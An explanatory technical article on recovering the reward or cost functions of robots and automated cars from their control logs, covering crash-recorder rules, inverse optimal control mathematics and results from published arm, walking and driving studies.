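# Inferring the goals of robots and autonomous vehicles from their control logs, and the safety uses of recovered reward functions

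## What control logs record and how a goal could be read from them

A reward function is a rule that scores what a machine does, with higher totals being better. An engineer can use it to compute how the machine should act. Inverse reinforcement learning works in the other direction, inferring the reward function from observed behaviour. Control engineers call the same problem inverse optimal control and usually state it with a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed.

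The main evidence for the goals of a robot or automated vehicle is its control log, a time-stamped record of the machine's commands and measured motion. A log can show when a car braked and how hard, but it does not by itself show whether the car braked to keep its distance, to save fuel, or because some term in its software favours low speed near junctions. Someone who could recover the reward behind the braking could use it to explain the behaviour to an investigator and to predict the next manoeuvre. They might also find that the machine pursues an objective other than the one its developers intended.

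Most published driving studies infer the rewards of human drivers, whose true rewards nobody knows. Good results on human driving do not show that a method can infer an automated car's goals.

### What the machines log

A robot arm records the angle, velocity and torque (turning force) of each joint, along with the torque or position its controller commanded. The Franka arm, which has seven joints and is common in robotics laboratories, exchanges these values with its controlling computer 1,000 times a second. At four values per joint, that is 28,000 numbers a second. Encoders measure joint angle directly and accurately, but velocity is usually calculated by subtracting successive angles, which amplifies noise. On arms without torque sensors, torque is estimated from motor current, and the estimate includes gearbox friction.

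A four-legged robot typically has twelve motors, three per leg, and logs the same quantities for each. It also logs the body's acceleration and rotation rate, and sometimes which feet are touching the ground. No sensor measures the body's speed over the ground directly, so software estimates it.

In legged robots, it is also unclear which number is the command. In many current designs, a neural network outputs target joint angles around 50 times a second, and a much faster loop in the motor drives converts each target into torque. An analyst can treat either the targets or the torques as the robot's choices. This decision can change the recovered reward function, because the stiffness of the fast loop counts as physics if the targets are the choices, but as part of the robot's decision-making if the torques are.

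A car's internal network carries the steering angle, brake and throttle commands, and speed, typically at 10 to 100 readings a second. Developers of automated cars also store camera and laser-scanner frames, at perhaps ten or twenty a second, and the software's list of detected objects. That list matters as much as the control data, because hard braking for a pedestrian and hard braking on an empty road can look identical in the control channels.

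### What the law requires a vehicle to keep

Developers hold logs that detailed, but a crash investigator or regulator can count only on the much smaller set of data that the law requires manufacturers to store.

In the United States, 49 CFR Part 563 standardises event data recorders, the crash recorders in light vehicles, but does not require manufacturers to fit them. NHTSA's final rule *Event Data Recorders* (2026) sets the current terms. A recorder must log three channels from before the crash: speed, throttle or accelerator-pedal position, and whether the brake was on. For now it need cover only the last five seconds, at two samples a second. A requirement for twenty seconds at ten samples a second phases in from 1 September 2028, starting with a quarter of each manufacturer's production and reaching all of it on 1 September 2031, with later dates for small manufacturers. The requirements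 for steering data apply only if the vehicle records steering anyway.

Five seconds at two samples a second gives about ten readings of three channels, or thirty numbers. At 100 km/h a car travels about 14 metres between readings. The brake entry does not distinguish a light touch from an emergency stop, and under the rule a pre-crash reading can be up to a second off its nominal time. Neither of the final tables has an entry for the surrounding traffic, or for whether a person or an automated system was driving. An IEEE vehicle-technology group had urged NHTSA to adopt a recording standard that includes the latter. Thirty numbers might be enough to estimate one weight in a very simple model of braking, but not to fit a model of driving. Even the 600 or so numbers from the longer window would leave out most of what the driver or automated system was reacting to.

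UN Regulation 157 takes a different approach. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate on roads with a physical divider and no pedestrians or cyclists. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties to it. Every car with such a system must carry a "data storage system for automated driving", but the compulsory contents amount to a diary of events. The regulation's text, from the UN's vehicle-rules body UNECE, lists them:

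- the system switching on or off, and demands that the driver take over
- emergency and minimum-risk manoeuvres
- detected collisions and severe failures
- lane changes, though some of these only when they come shortly before trouble

For each event, the car stores a flag, the reason if one applies, the date, and the time to within a second. The software version must also be identifiable. The list does not include steering angle, braking force or speed. According to a footnote, 2,500 timestamps correspond to about six months of use, or roughly fourteen a day.

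This suits the recording system's purpose, which the responsible UN working group described as monitoring safety performance and establishing when the automated system was in control, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. Where the car also has a crash recorder, an investigator can read the last 30 seconds of flags alongside the recorder's data to learn who was driving. Recent amendments appear to leave the storage list unchanged. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) concerns lane changes and system status, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that a further change, which the UN working party backed in September 2026, concerns safety management.

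A broader rule, draft UN Regulation 185, covers automated driving systems in general. UN News (2026) reported in June that it would take effect in about a month. But under the formal notice (United Nations, 2026), the parties have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. It was therefore not in force in December 2026.

If the draft passes, investigators should get something closer to a control log. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, which summarises the UN group's recommendations on storage, describes continuous data on vehicle motion and sensors around triggering events such as collisions. A correction to the draft, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires camera images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after. Fourteen seconds around a crash is still an unrepresentative sample of a car's general behaviour,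 so anyone who wants to recover a reward function will need the developer's own logs.

### From a log to a reward function

Before inferring a goal, the analyst has to describe the log in terms of decision-making. For example, in *Inverse Learning for Human-Adaptive Motion Planning*, Menner, Berntorp and colleagues (2019) studied four people in a driving simulator, one of whom had professional test-driver training. The drivers' true rewards were unknown.

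The **state** is the machine's situation at one moment. In this study the car's state is five numbers: two position coordinates, heading, speed and the angle of the front wheels. The **action** is the command given in that state, here a forward acceleration and a rate of turning the wheels. A **dynamics model** is a set of equations, or a simulator, used to compute the next state from the current state and action. Here speed changes at the commanded acceleration, the wheel angle changes at the commanded rate, and the heading turns at v·tan(δ)/L, where v is speed, δ the wheel angle and L the distance between the axles. The model advances in steps of half a second. A **trajectory** is a sequence of states and actions over time, and each driver produced half an hour of recorded driving. The **policy** is whatever turns a state into an action, such as the person driving in the simulator or the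 software in an automated car, which is often a neural network.

Most work then assumes that the reward is a weighted sum:

R(s, a) = w₁·φ₁(s, a) + w₂·φ₂(s, a) + … + wₙ·φₙ(s, a)

Each φ is a **feature**, a measurable quantity such as jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) or headway (the gap to the car in front). Each w is a **weight**, the number that sets how much the feature counts. Menner and colleagues use distance from the lane centre, departure from a target speed, acceleration, and closeness to other cars as features. They estimate how much deviation a driver tolerates in each, and a small tolerance has the same effect as a large weight.

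The analyst chooses the features, and a motive missing from the list cannot appear in the result. Its effects will instead look like a preference for something on the list. For example, if the list includes speed but not the view, a driver who slows down to look at the sea will appear to prefer driving slowly.

In the forward problem, an engineer has a reward function and a dynamics model and looks for the policy with the highest total reward. Reinforcement learning and optimal control both do this. In the inverse problem, the analyst has trajectories, and usually a dynamics model, and looks for a reward function under which the recorded actions were good choices. Menner and colleagues ask of the observed behaviour, "what is the underlying objective that caused it?", which presupposes that some objective did cause it.

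In 1964, Rudolf Kalman posed the control engineer's version of this problem by asking which linear feedback rules are optimal for some quadratic cost. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the reinforcement learning version in 2000. *Learning from humans*, in The Gradient, recounts that they saw even then that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, including one that is zero everywhere.

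### A one-step example

Take a machine that moves along a line and wants only to be at zero. It starts at x₀, applies a single push u, and lands at x₁ = x₀ + u. It pays a cost for ending up away from zero and a cost for effort:

J(u) = q·x₁² + r·u² = q·(x₀ + u)² + r·u²

Here q and r are the weights, both positive. The forward problem is to find the cheapest push. Setting the derivative 2q·(x₀ + u) + 2r·u to zero gives

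u = −q·x₀ / (q + r)

If effort is nearly free, the machine goes almost all the way to zero. If effort is expensive it barely moves.

Now suppose that q and r are unknown and the log has one row: x₀ = 1, u = −0.8. Then q/(q + r) = 0.8, so q/r = 4. The machine's objective penalizes squared distance from zero four times as heavily as squared effort. Only this ratio can be recovered from the log, because weights of 4 and 1 produce the same push as weights of 400 and 100. More rows of the same kind would not distinguish them.

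More rows can still help check the model. A second row with x₀ = 2 and u = −1.6 fits the same ratio. If the second row instead has x₀ = 2 and u = −1, it implies a ratio of 1, and no single pair of weights fits both it and the first row. Something in the model is then wrong, perhaps because the motor cannot push harder than 1.

The example also shows how sensitive the recovered ratio can be to measurement error. If k is the fraction of the distance that the machine covers, then q/r = k/(1 − k). If the true push is 0.8 but the sensor reads 0.82, the recovered ratio rises from 4 to about 4.6, which is tolerable. But the ratio is 49 for a machine that covers 98% of the distance and 99 for one that covers 99%, so a reading error of 0.01 doubles the answer. The harder a machine drives towards its target, the less precisely we can recover its relative weight on effort from its log.

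The same row of data can answer two other questions that are easy to confuse with the inverse problem.

| Task | What the analyst fits | Answer from the one-step log |
|---|---|---|
| Copying behaviour (imitation learning) | The action, given the state | u = −0.8·x₀ |
| Identifying the physics (system identification) | The next state, given the state and action | x₁ = x₀ + u |
| Inferring the objective (inverse optimal control) | The cost under which the action is best | q/r = 4 |

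On this log the copied rule and the recovered cost make identical predictions, but their predictions differ when the physics changes. Suppose wear halves the effect of each push, so that x₁ = x₀ + 0.5·u. The copied rule still gives −0.8, while minimising the recovered cost under the new physics gives −1, a harder push to make up for the weak motor. This is the sense in which Ng and Russell, in a passage that The Gradient quotes, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The recovered cost predicts better only if the machine recomputes its action when its physics changes. If its software is a fixed rule that multiplies the position by −0.8, the copied rule predicts correctly and the recovered cost does not.

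The inferred ratio also depends on a correct model of the physics. If the motor had been at half strength when the machine made the logged push of −0.8, the true ratio would have been about 2.7, but an analyst who assumed full strength would still have reported 4.

### Intended, written and recovered objectives

The one-step example had a single objective to find, but a real automated car has at least two before any inference begins, and the inference adds another. An imaginary motorway car can serve as an example.

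The **intended objective** is what the people responsible want, which is to carry passengers along the motorway safely, without alarming them or other drivers. Nobody can code that directly. The **written reward** is what the developers code or train with. Suppose it penalizes jerk, straying from 110 km/h, and leaving a gap of less than two seconds to the car ahead in the same lane, but has no term for changing lanes. A car trained on it may learn to move into the next lane whenever the gap closes, because slowing down is penalized and a smooth lane change is not.

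The **recovered reward** is the reward function an analyst infers from the resulting log. If the features are speed, gap, jerk and lane changes, a good inference would put substantial weight on the first three and almost none on lane changes. The recovered reward would then match the written reward, but both would differ from the intended objective, because the developers never meant the car to weave through traffic.

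Training can also go wrong even when the written reward is correct. If the left lane was always emptier in the training simulator, the car may come to favour the left lane even when it is full. The recovered reward would then include a preference for the left lane that is not in the code. But the same mismatch would arise if the analyst had left out a feature that is correlated with being in the left lane, such as distance from merging traffic. So a gap between the written and recovered rewards may come from a fault in the car or in the inference, and it takes further evidence to tell which.

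Human drivers have no written reward to compare with an inferred one. Menner and colleagues told their drivers to aim for 50 km/h and, in one of the two recorded tasks, to keep to the right-hand lane. These instructions give part of the intended objective, but they don't specify how each driver traded comfort against distance from other cars, which the study set out to estimate.

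## Recovering a cost function from joint torques

In the one-step example, the analyst used calculus to derive a formula for the best push and found the weights from it. A robot arm has no such formula because each joint's motion disturbs the others, gravity's pull changes with the pose, and the torque at one moment affects everything that follows. Analysts can still recover the weights from logged torques, and most of their methods belong to one of two families.

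### Guessing the weights or solving for them

Nested methods work by trial and error. The analyst guesses some weights, solves the forward control problem with them, compares the resulting motion with the log, adjusts the weights and repeats. In the one-step example, a guess of q/r = 1 produces a push of −0.5, which is weaker than the logged −0.8. A guess of 9 produces −0.9, which is too strong, and the search converges on 4. The advantage of this approach is that it tests whether the weights reproduce the motion, but every guess requires solving the full control problem. For human movement, this often takes several days of computing, according to *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2025).

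Optimality-condition methods skip the forward problem. If a motion is optimal, no small change in torque can lower its cost. The analyst writes this condition as a set of equations, substitutes the logged values, and solves for the weights. In the one-step example, the only equation is 0.4q − 1.6r = 0, which gives the ratio of 4 directly.

Control engineers often have only one recorded motion of a machine whose physics they know, as *Data-Driven Inverse Optimal Control for Continuous-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes, whereas computer scientists tend to use large datasets and allow for randomness. Torque logs suit the engineers' approach because the log of a single arm movement can contain thousands of samples.

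### From a logged motion to linear equations

Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, give a derivation that covers most optimality-condition methods. Suppose that the machine's state x has n numbers, such as joint angles and velocities, and that its action u has m numbers, one torque per joint. The torque uₖ carries the machine from one state to the next:

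xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ)

The cost is again a weighted sum of features, here p of them, added up over all the steps:

J = Σₖ [w₁·φ₁(xₖ, uₖ) + … + wₚ·φₚ(xₖ, uₖ)]

The machine cannot choose its states freely, because they have to obey the physics. The standard way to handle this is to build a **Lagrangian**, which adds the physics to the cost:

L = J + Σₖ λₖ·(f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ) − xₖ)

The bracket is zero for any motion that obeys the dynamics model, so the extra terms do not change that motion's cost. The multipliers λₖ are the **costates**, one for each number in the state at each step. A costate is the rate at which the remaining cost would rise if that number increased slightly. For example, if an arm is swinging too fast towards its target, the costate for its velocity is positive, because extra speed would require more braking torque later, which would raise the cost.

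At an optimum, the slope of L with respect to every state and every torque is zero. These are the **stationarity conditions**:

λₖ = Gₖ·w + Aₖ·λₖ₊₁  (from the states)

0 = Eₖ·w + Bₖ·λₖ  (from the torques)

Gₖ and Eₖ contain the derivatives of the features with respect to the state and the torque. Aₖ contains the derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one, and Bₖ contains the derivatives of the state with respect to the torque that produced it. The first condition means that a small change in the state affects the cost at both the current step and later ones. The second means that any increase in cost from adding a little torque would be exactly offset by a decrease elsewhere.

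The analyst can calculate all four sets of slopes from the log and the dynamics model. The only unknowns are the weights and the costates, and they appear only multiplied by known numbers. The equations for the weights are therefore linear, however complicated the arm's physics is.

### When the log is long enough

A one-second log at 1,000 samples a second has 1,000 sets of costates, which are needed only to find the weights. Jin and colleagues eliminate all but one set. Working backwards from the costate just after the last logged step, they use the first condition to write every earlier costate in terms of the weights and that final costate. Substituting these into the second condition leaves m equations per logged step, with only p + n unknowns in total. The **recovery matrix** holds the known coefficients of these equations.

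The remaining costate represents all the expected cost of the machine's motion after the recording stops. Earlier methods based on optimality conditions omit it when they work from part of a motion, effectively assuming that the movement ended with the recording.

The machine on a line shows why this matters. Suppose that it now keeps moving after the first push, covering 80% of the remaining distance each time. Its positions are 1, 0.2, 0.04 and so on, and its pushes are −0.8, −0.16, −0.032 and so on. After the first push the log gives one equation:

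0.4q − 1.6r + λ₂ = 0

Leaving out λ₂ gives the old answer, q/r = 4. After the second push there are two equations, which share the costate λ₃:

0.48q − 1.6r + λ₃ = 0

0.08q − 0.32r + λ₃ = 0

Subtracting one from the other gives the correct ratio, q/r = 3.2. When the cost function also penalizes distance at later steps, pushing hard now reduces those later penalties too, so the same push implies a lower weight on distance.

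The **rank** of the recovery matrix is the number of independent equations in it. As in the one-step example, a log can determine the p + n unknowns only up to an overall scale, and this requires p + n − 1 independent equations. Jin and colleagues prove that when the rank equals p + n − 1, the solution gives the true weights up to scale, with zeros for any listed features that the machine ignores. They assume that the motion is optimal, the dynamics model is correct, and the list includes every feature that matters.

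A lower rank means that different sets of weights fit the log equally well. More data may solve the problem, because under a mild condition on the dynamics the rank never falls as samples arrive. But if two different combinations of the analyst's features would both make the motion optimal, the rank stays too low no matter how long the recording is.

A machine at rest is the extreme case. Once the machine on a line reaches zero, its position and push are both zero, and every new sample gives the equation 0·q + 0·r + λ = 0. Even an hour of these samples contains no information about q or r, because staying at the target is optimal under any positive weights.

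The rank can also be too high. With p + n independent equations, the only solution is zero for every weight, so no combination of the listed features explains the motion. If the third push had been −0.02 instead of −0.032, the first two pushes would still imply a ratio of 3.2, but the second and third would imply 3.5. The most likely explanation is a missing feature, although a wrong dynamics model has the same effect. The test is therefore useful for safety work, where an analyst looking for an unintended objective cannot be sure they have listed the right features.

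Measurement noise makes almost every real matrix full rank, so Jin and colleagues compare the matrix's two smallest singular values, which measure how close the equations come to leaving some combination of the unknowns undetermined. They treat the data as sufficient if the second smallest is at least 100 times the smallest. When they later studied people squatting, they lowered this threshold to 6 because features chosen by experience do not satisfy the optimality conditions exactly. A low ratio may mean that the log contains too little information or that the feature list is wrong. The ratio alone does not distinguish these cases, so the warning about missing features is much less clear on real data than in the theorem.

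### Tests with known weights

The first test by Jin and colleagues used a linear system with a quadratic cost, a textbook problem that computers can solve exactly. The system had two state variables and one control variable, and the motion lasted 100 steps. The true weights on the squares of these three variables were, in that order, 0.507, 0.845 and 0.169, a ratio of 3 to 5 to 1.

Most of the information was in the first ten steps, after which the system had almost settled. From recordings that began at step 6 or later, the older method converged to weights of 0.018, −0.382 and 0.924, and stayed there until the recording reached the end of the motion. These weights mainly penalize effort and reward keeping the second state variable far from zero, whereas the true cost function penalized effort least and that variable most. Even near the start of the motion, moving the first sample from step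 1 to step 3 raised the number of samples the older method needed from 25 to 60. The recovery matrix gave the right weights after about 20 samples wherever the recording began, apart from small fluctuations due to rounding when the motion was almost zero.

For the second test, Jin and colleagues simulated a two-link arm moving in a vertical plane. Each link was a metre long and weighed a kilogram. An optimal-control program computed a one-second movement, in 2,000 steps, that minimised 0.6 times the squared torque at the first joint plus 0.4 times the squared torque at the second. Jin and colleagues then added noise to the motion and calculated the torques from the noisy motion with the arm's equations. They started the recovery at nearly every point in the movement and averaged the results:

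| Standard deviation of noise | Average samples needed | Average error in weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 65 | 0.0018 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 0.0017 |
| 0.001 | 289 | 0.0010 |

The error is the distance between the recovered and true weights, relative to the size of the true weights, so all three errors are below 0.2%. The error is smallest with the most noise because the method collects more data before returning an estimate. Without noise, three samples could in principle have been enough, because the arm's four state variables and two features require five independent equations and each sample provides two. A very small amount of noise therefore accounts for nearly all of the 65 samples in the first row.

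Irrelevant features further increase the amount of data needed. At the middle noise level, Jin and colleagues added the cubes and fourth powers of the torques to the feature list one at a time. The average number of samples needed rose from 101 to 129, 244, 290 and 414, and the error rose from 0.0017 to 0.0032. At least in this setting, an analyst who is unsure which features matter can therefore include more of them, and the main drawback is needing more data.

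But the setting was very favourable. The arm's motion was optimal because a solver had computed it from the cost that the method was meant to recover. The arm's dynamics were known exactly, the list of features always included the true ones, and the torques came from the same equations used in the analysis. The test shows that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold.

### How much noise the methods tolerate

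Other researchers have found optimality-condition methods much more fragile. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2025), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, cite earlier work in which noise of only 0.1 degrees in the joint angles of a simulated two-joint arm led to large errors in both the weights and the motion. They argue that nobody should use the usual version of the method, which finds the weights that come closest to satisfying the optimality equations at the logged motion, on human data. With noise, the logged motion is no longer optimal for any weights, and weights that nearly satisfy the equations need not produce a similar motion. They complain that researchers rarely check this by solving the control problem again with the weights they found.

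Jin and colleagues' results look better than this, even at higher noise. In a later test on a simulated arm, they added noise of 0.01 (about 0.6 degrees if applied to an angle in radians), and the error was only 0.0014. But that took an average of 555 samples, and the list had only two features. The longer recordings averaged out the noise, which may explain much of the difference.

Bečanović and colleagues propose a compromise between the families. Their method searches for the weights and the machine's true motion at the same time. The motion has to satisfy the optimality equations exactly while staying as close as possible to the noisy log. On a simulated two-joint arm with five candidate features, this took 0.55 seconds on average, compared with 8.24 seconds for a nested method. When they added noise of between 0.1 and 10 degrees to each joint, the recovered motion stayed close to the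 true one, and its error grew in proportion to the noise.

The weights were less reliable. At some noise levels the method reproduced the motion well with the wrong weights, which Bečanović and colleagues attribute to features that rise and fall together, such as joint velocity and jerk. Shifting weight from one such feature to the other barely changes the optimal motion, so a small amount of noise can change which weights the method recovers. An analyst who checked only the fit would not have noticed the error. The method also leaves out torque limits and other inequality constraints, which a real arm might well reach.

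### Contact

When a robot arm pushes a drawer or wipes a table, its motion depends on contact forces as well as its controller's commands. The table stops the hand from going lower, and an analyst who ignores this may conclude that the arm's cost function favors keeping the hand at that height.

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions extend the stationarity conditions to such cases. Each constraint, such as "the hand may not go below the surface", has a multiplier that represents how strongly the constraint acts on the motion. The multiplier must be zero whenever the hand is clear of the surface. If the log records when contact occurred, the analyst knows which multipliers can be non-zero, and the equations remain linear in the unknowns.

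Englert and Toussaint, in *Inverse KKT*, use these conditions to infer costs from demonstrations of manipulation skills that involve contact. When the cost is a weighted sum of features, finding the weights becomes a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly. The method also identifies which task spaces matter, such as whether the skill depends on the position of the hand or of the object it moves. A fuller journal version by Englert, Vien and Toussaint uses the same framework, which does not require perfectly optimal demonstrations because it looks for the weights that violate the conditions least. This tolerance is useful with human demonstrations, but it also causes the weakness that Bečanović and colleagues describe.

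In the methods so far, the analyst supplies the constraints. *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task* (2018) describes a way to learn both the constraints and the cost from the data. Three people each held one end of a jointed object while a robot moved it. A quadratic cost combined with limits on shoulder movement predicted their arm movements well, and each person needed a separate model. The robot only disturbed the object, so the inferred goals and limits are those of the people.

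### Walking

Legged machines hit the ground at every step, and each impact abruptly changes their velocity. *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking* (Rebula, Schaal and colleagues, 2021) tested how well a nested method works despite these impacts. The simulated walker had five links (a torso, two thighs and two shanks). Its cost combined squared hip torque, squared knee torque and the torques' rate of change, with weights the researchers set.

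The method starts from a single observed walking step and generates other possible steps around it. It looks for weights under which the observed step has a lower cost than every alternative, computes the lowest-cost step for those weights, and adds it to the alternatives. It repeats this for at most 25 rounds and returns the weights whose lowest-cost step came closest to the observed one. With the correct model and features, the average error in the weights was below 1% at both the normal walking speed and a faster one.

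Rebula and colleagues then introduced four kinds of mistake:

- noise equal to 5% of each signal's range
- a model whose leg segments were 10% too heavy
- a model that had to walk 10% faster than the observed walker
- three extra features that played no part in the true cost: torso angle, step length and foot height

The method still identified the most important part of the cost when the leg mass or speed was wrong. Of the four cases, noise gave the worst match to the recorded motion but the smallest error in the weights. Rebula and colleagues suggest this is because the method allows only physically possible steps, which smooths out much of the noise.

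The extra features reduced the accuracy of the recovered cost the most. When the three true costs had equal weights, the method gave substantial weight to torso angle and foot height, yet the resulting step matched the observed one about as well as under ideal conditions. The arm study by Bečanović and colleagues also recovered a wrong cost that fit well.

Jin and colleagues found extra features fairly harmless, even though their features were powers of the same torques, which Rebula and colleagues give as an example of features that are hard to separate. The difference is probably due to the data each method uses. The recovery matrix uses equations from every moment of the movement, and the slopes of a square and a cube differ whenever the torque changes, whereas the walking method compares only the total of each feature over a whole step. Jin's results also don't cover features linked by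 the mechanics of the body, such as foot height and step length.

In an earlier paper, *Inverse Optimal Control for Humanoid Locomotion*, Park and Levine used a much larger model, a simulated humanoid with 29 degrees of freedom. They fitted a separate torque weight for each joint using a local version of maximum-entropy IRL, which treats costly actions as unlikely rather than impossible. The recovered reward produced plausible running, and when they simulated a sideways push of 5,000 newtons for a tenth of a second, the humanoid took a large step to the side to avoid falling.

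It is less clear whose goal this reward represents. The joint angles came from motion capture of a person running, whose true reward nobody knows, but the person's torques were not recorded. Park and Levine generated torques by having the simulated humanoid follow the recorded angles, so the software that chose the torques had an explicit reward, which was to match those angles. They left that objective out of the feature list, except for the shoulders and elbows, because it would not carry over to new terrain. The arm-matching feature received the largest weight, 2,180. Weights on different features are hard to compare, but this is what one would expect if the method had recovered part of the tracking software's objective. The recovered reward was useful for generating new running motions, which was the aim, but it leaves out most of the angle-matching objective that produced the torques.

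### Costs that change during a movement

So far the weights have been fixed for the whole movement. But a person reaching for a cup may care about speed at first and accuracy at the end, and a robot may switch between modes. Fitting a single set of weights to such a log gives an average that may not describe any part of it.

In *Inverse Optimal Control for Multiphase Cost Functions*, Jin, Kulić and colleagues handle a cost function that changes partway through a log by computing the recovery matrix over a moving window. From each starting point, they extend the window until it contains enough data to determine the weights, then solve for them. When a window spans a change in the cost, the matrix's rank usually jumps to its maximum because no single set of weights fits the data on both sides. An excessive rank can therefore indicate a change of objective as well as a missing feature.

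They tested this on a simulated arm that made three one-second movements, each with different weights on the two squared torques:

| Phase | True weights | Average recovered weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.7501, 0.2499 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4998, 0.5002 |
| 3 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.1998, 0.8012 |

The estimated times of the changes were accurate to within about two milliseconds. An older method with a fixed window detected that the phases differed, but its estimates of the weights were off by 15% to 18%.

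They then applied the method to six people doing squats, with torques calculated from a model of the body. During the squats, nearly all the weight in the cost function fell on joint acceleration. Between squats, about a third moved to joint power. The phases matched the visible movements at least 90% of the time, which supports using the method to divide up a recording. This match does not show that the weights were right, because the true costs were unknown.

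More recent work lets the weights change far more often. It builds on an algorithm from *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025), which proposes a small change to the weights, solves the control problem again, and keeps the change only if the new motion is closer to the demonstration. The algorithm solves the control problem far fewer times than older nested methods do. It converged in two to six rounds on three obstacle courses for a simulated point mass, and the researchers also tried it on a simulated Kuka arm. They generated the demonstrations in both experiments from weights they had set.

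The 2025 study of human reaching applied this algorithm, with seven candidate features, to two people pointing at a bar. With a single set of weights, the predicted joint angles were off by 10.4 degrees on average. Dividing the movement into six segments with separate weights reduced the error to 6.4 degrees, and using eight segments reduced it to 5.6. On movements not used for fitting, including the second person's, the error was about 8 degrees, so only part of the improvement was overfitting.

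Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) extended the work to 15 people in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With weights fitted separately to each person and starting posture, the average error was 9.6 degrees, compared with 15.4 for earlier results with fixed weights. They also fitted one changing set of weights to everyone, and report that this reduced the error by about 27%. However, the errors they list for the five postures average 12.5 degrees, only about 20% below the corresponding average for the earlier results.

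Such flexible weights may also be hard to interpret, because they can compensate for a missing feature. In the 2026 study, all seven weights could change every two samples, which gives three and a half free weights per sample for an arm with only two joint torques. If a person slows down near the bar to avoid hitting it, and the list has no feature for accuracy, a rising penalty on acceleration will account for the slowing. Sharing the weights across 15 people makes this kind of overfitting harder, but does not rule out a feature that was missing for all of them. With a robot, the analyst could at least ask its developers whether the cost function they wrote was supposed to change.

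### Torques from physical robots

There appears to be no published test that recovers a known cost from torques chosen by a physical robot's own controller, though the literature is large and may contain one. The studies above used simulated machines or human movement, and several calculated the torques rather than measuring them.

In the closest work, *Guided Cost Learning* (2016), Finn, Levine and Abbeel used a neural network as the cost function and did not need a dynamics model in advance. They tested the method in simulation and on real manipulation tasks with a torque-controlled robot. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) reports that these tasks included moving dishes and pouring water with a PR2, a two-armed research robot, and that people gave the demonstrations by guiding its arm by hand. The recordings therefore captured human choices. The robot's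 success shows that the learned cost was good enough to perform the task, but there was no written cost to compare it with.

A direct test would not be hard to design, because many robots run controllers that repeatedly minimise a cost with weights that engineers tuned by hand. The engineers could record one of these robots' torques and give them to an analyst who has not seen the weights. The analyst would have to cope with a real arm's sensor errors and gearbox friction, whereas Jin's simulated arm had no gearbox.

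## Recovering a reward function from steering and braking

A car's physics is simpler than a robot arm's, but much of driving is a response to other traffic, and drivers don't handle the same gap the same way every time. The optimality conditions used to recover an arm's weights assume that each movement was the best one available, which is a poor assumption for everyday driving. Driving studies therefore mostly use **maximum-entropy IRL**, which allows for suboptimal actions. Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced it in 2008, and Park and Levine used a version of it on their running humanoid.

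### From signals to features

An analyst with a car's own control log can compute the car's path from the commands using the dynamics model, and take the positions of other vehicles from the software's object list.

Researchers outside the car companies rarely have the steering and braking commands, so they usually start from recorded positions. They take differences between successive positions to get speed, then repeat the process to get acceleration and jerk. As with a robot arm's joint angles, each round of differences amplifies the errors. At ten readings a second, a single position error of 10 centimetres creates an apparent acceleration of 20 m/s², about twice the hardest braking an ordinary car can manage.

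Smoothing removes most of this, but it also removes some of the drivers' real motion. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied people driving along 640 metres of US Highway 101, whose true rewards were unknown. They smoothed the recorded positions over two-second windows. They then replaced each five-second piece of driving with a polynomial curve with the same starting state and end conditions, because the jittery real motion hardly ever matched the smooth alternatives they wanted to compare it with. A driver who braked sharply and recovered within five seconds would therefore look much like one who drove smoothly. The comfort weights in this study probably describe where drivers ended up, and at what speed, better than they describe how drivers used the pedals.

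The features were as follows:

| Feature | Value at each moment |
|---|---|
| Speed | The car's speed |
| Comfort | The size of the forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and forward jerk (three separate features) |
| Risk ahead | e^(−h), where h is the headway in seconds to the car in front |
| Risk behind | The same, for the car behind |
| Collision | 1 if the car hits something, otherwise 0 |
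| Effect on others | The total braking that the car forces on vehicles behind it |

Headway in seconds is the gap divided by the speed of the following car. A car travelling at 15 m/s with a 30-metre gap has a headway of two seconds and a risk value of 0.14. Halving the gap raises the value to 0.37. Huang and colleagues added up each feature over the five seconds and divided by the largest total in the dataset, so that every feature ran from 0 to 1. The weights therefore depend on the most extreme driving in the dataset and are not directly comparable with weights from another dataset.

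The formula for a feature can matter as much as its name. Huang and colleagues' speed feature grows with speed. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) uses the squared difference from the speed limit. A habitual speeder would appear to care a great deal about speed under the first formula and very little under the second.

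Huang and colleagues treat lane position as a choice of lane, whereas *Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) measures the distance from the lane centre and the kerb. Its twelve features also include a penalty for creeping forward where a full stop would be better, and another for conflict areas such as zebra crossings.

### Trajectories as probabilities

Maximum-entropy IRL assigns a probability to every trajectory the driver might have taken. Many sets of probabilities would reproduce the average feature values in the log. The method uses the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, because it assumes as little as possible beyond those averages.

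This is a constrained problem, so it has a Lagrangian, like the arm's. Let f(τ) be the list of feature totals for a trajectory τ. Setting the slope of the Lagrangian with respect to each probability to zero gives

−log P(τ) − 1 − c·f(τ) − μ = 0

Here c contains one multiplier for each feature, and μ is the multiplier that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for P(τ) gives

P(τ) = exp(−c·f(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(−c·f(τ′))

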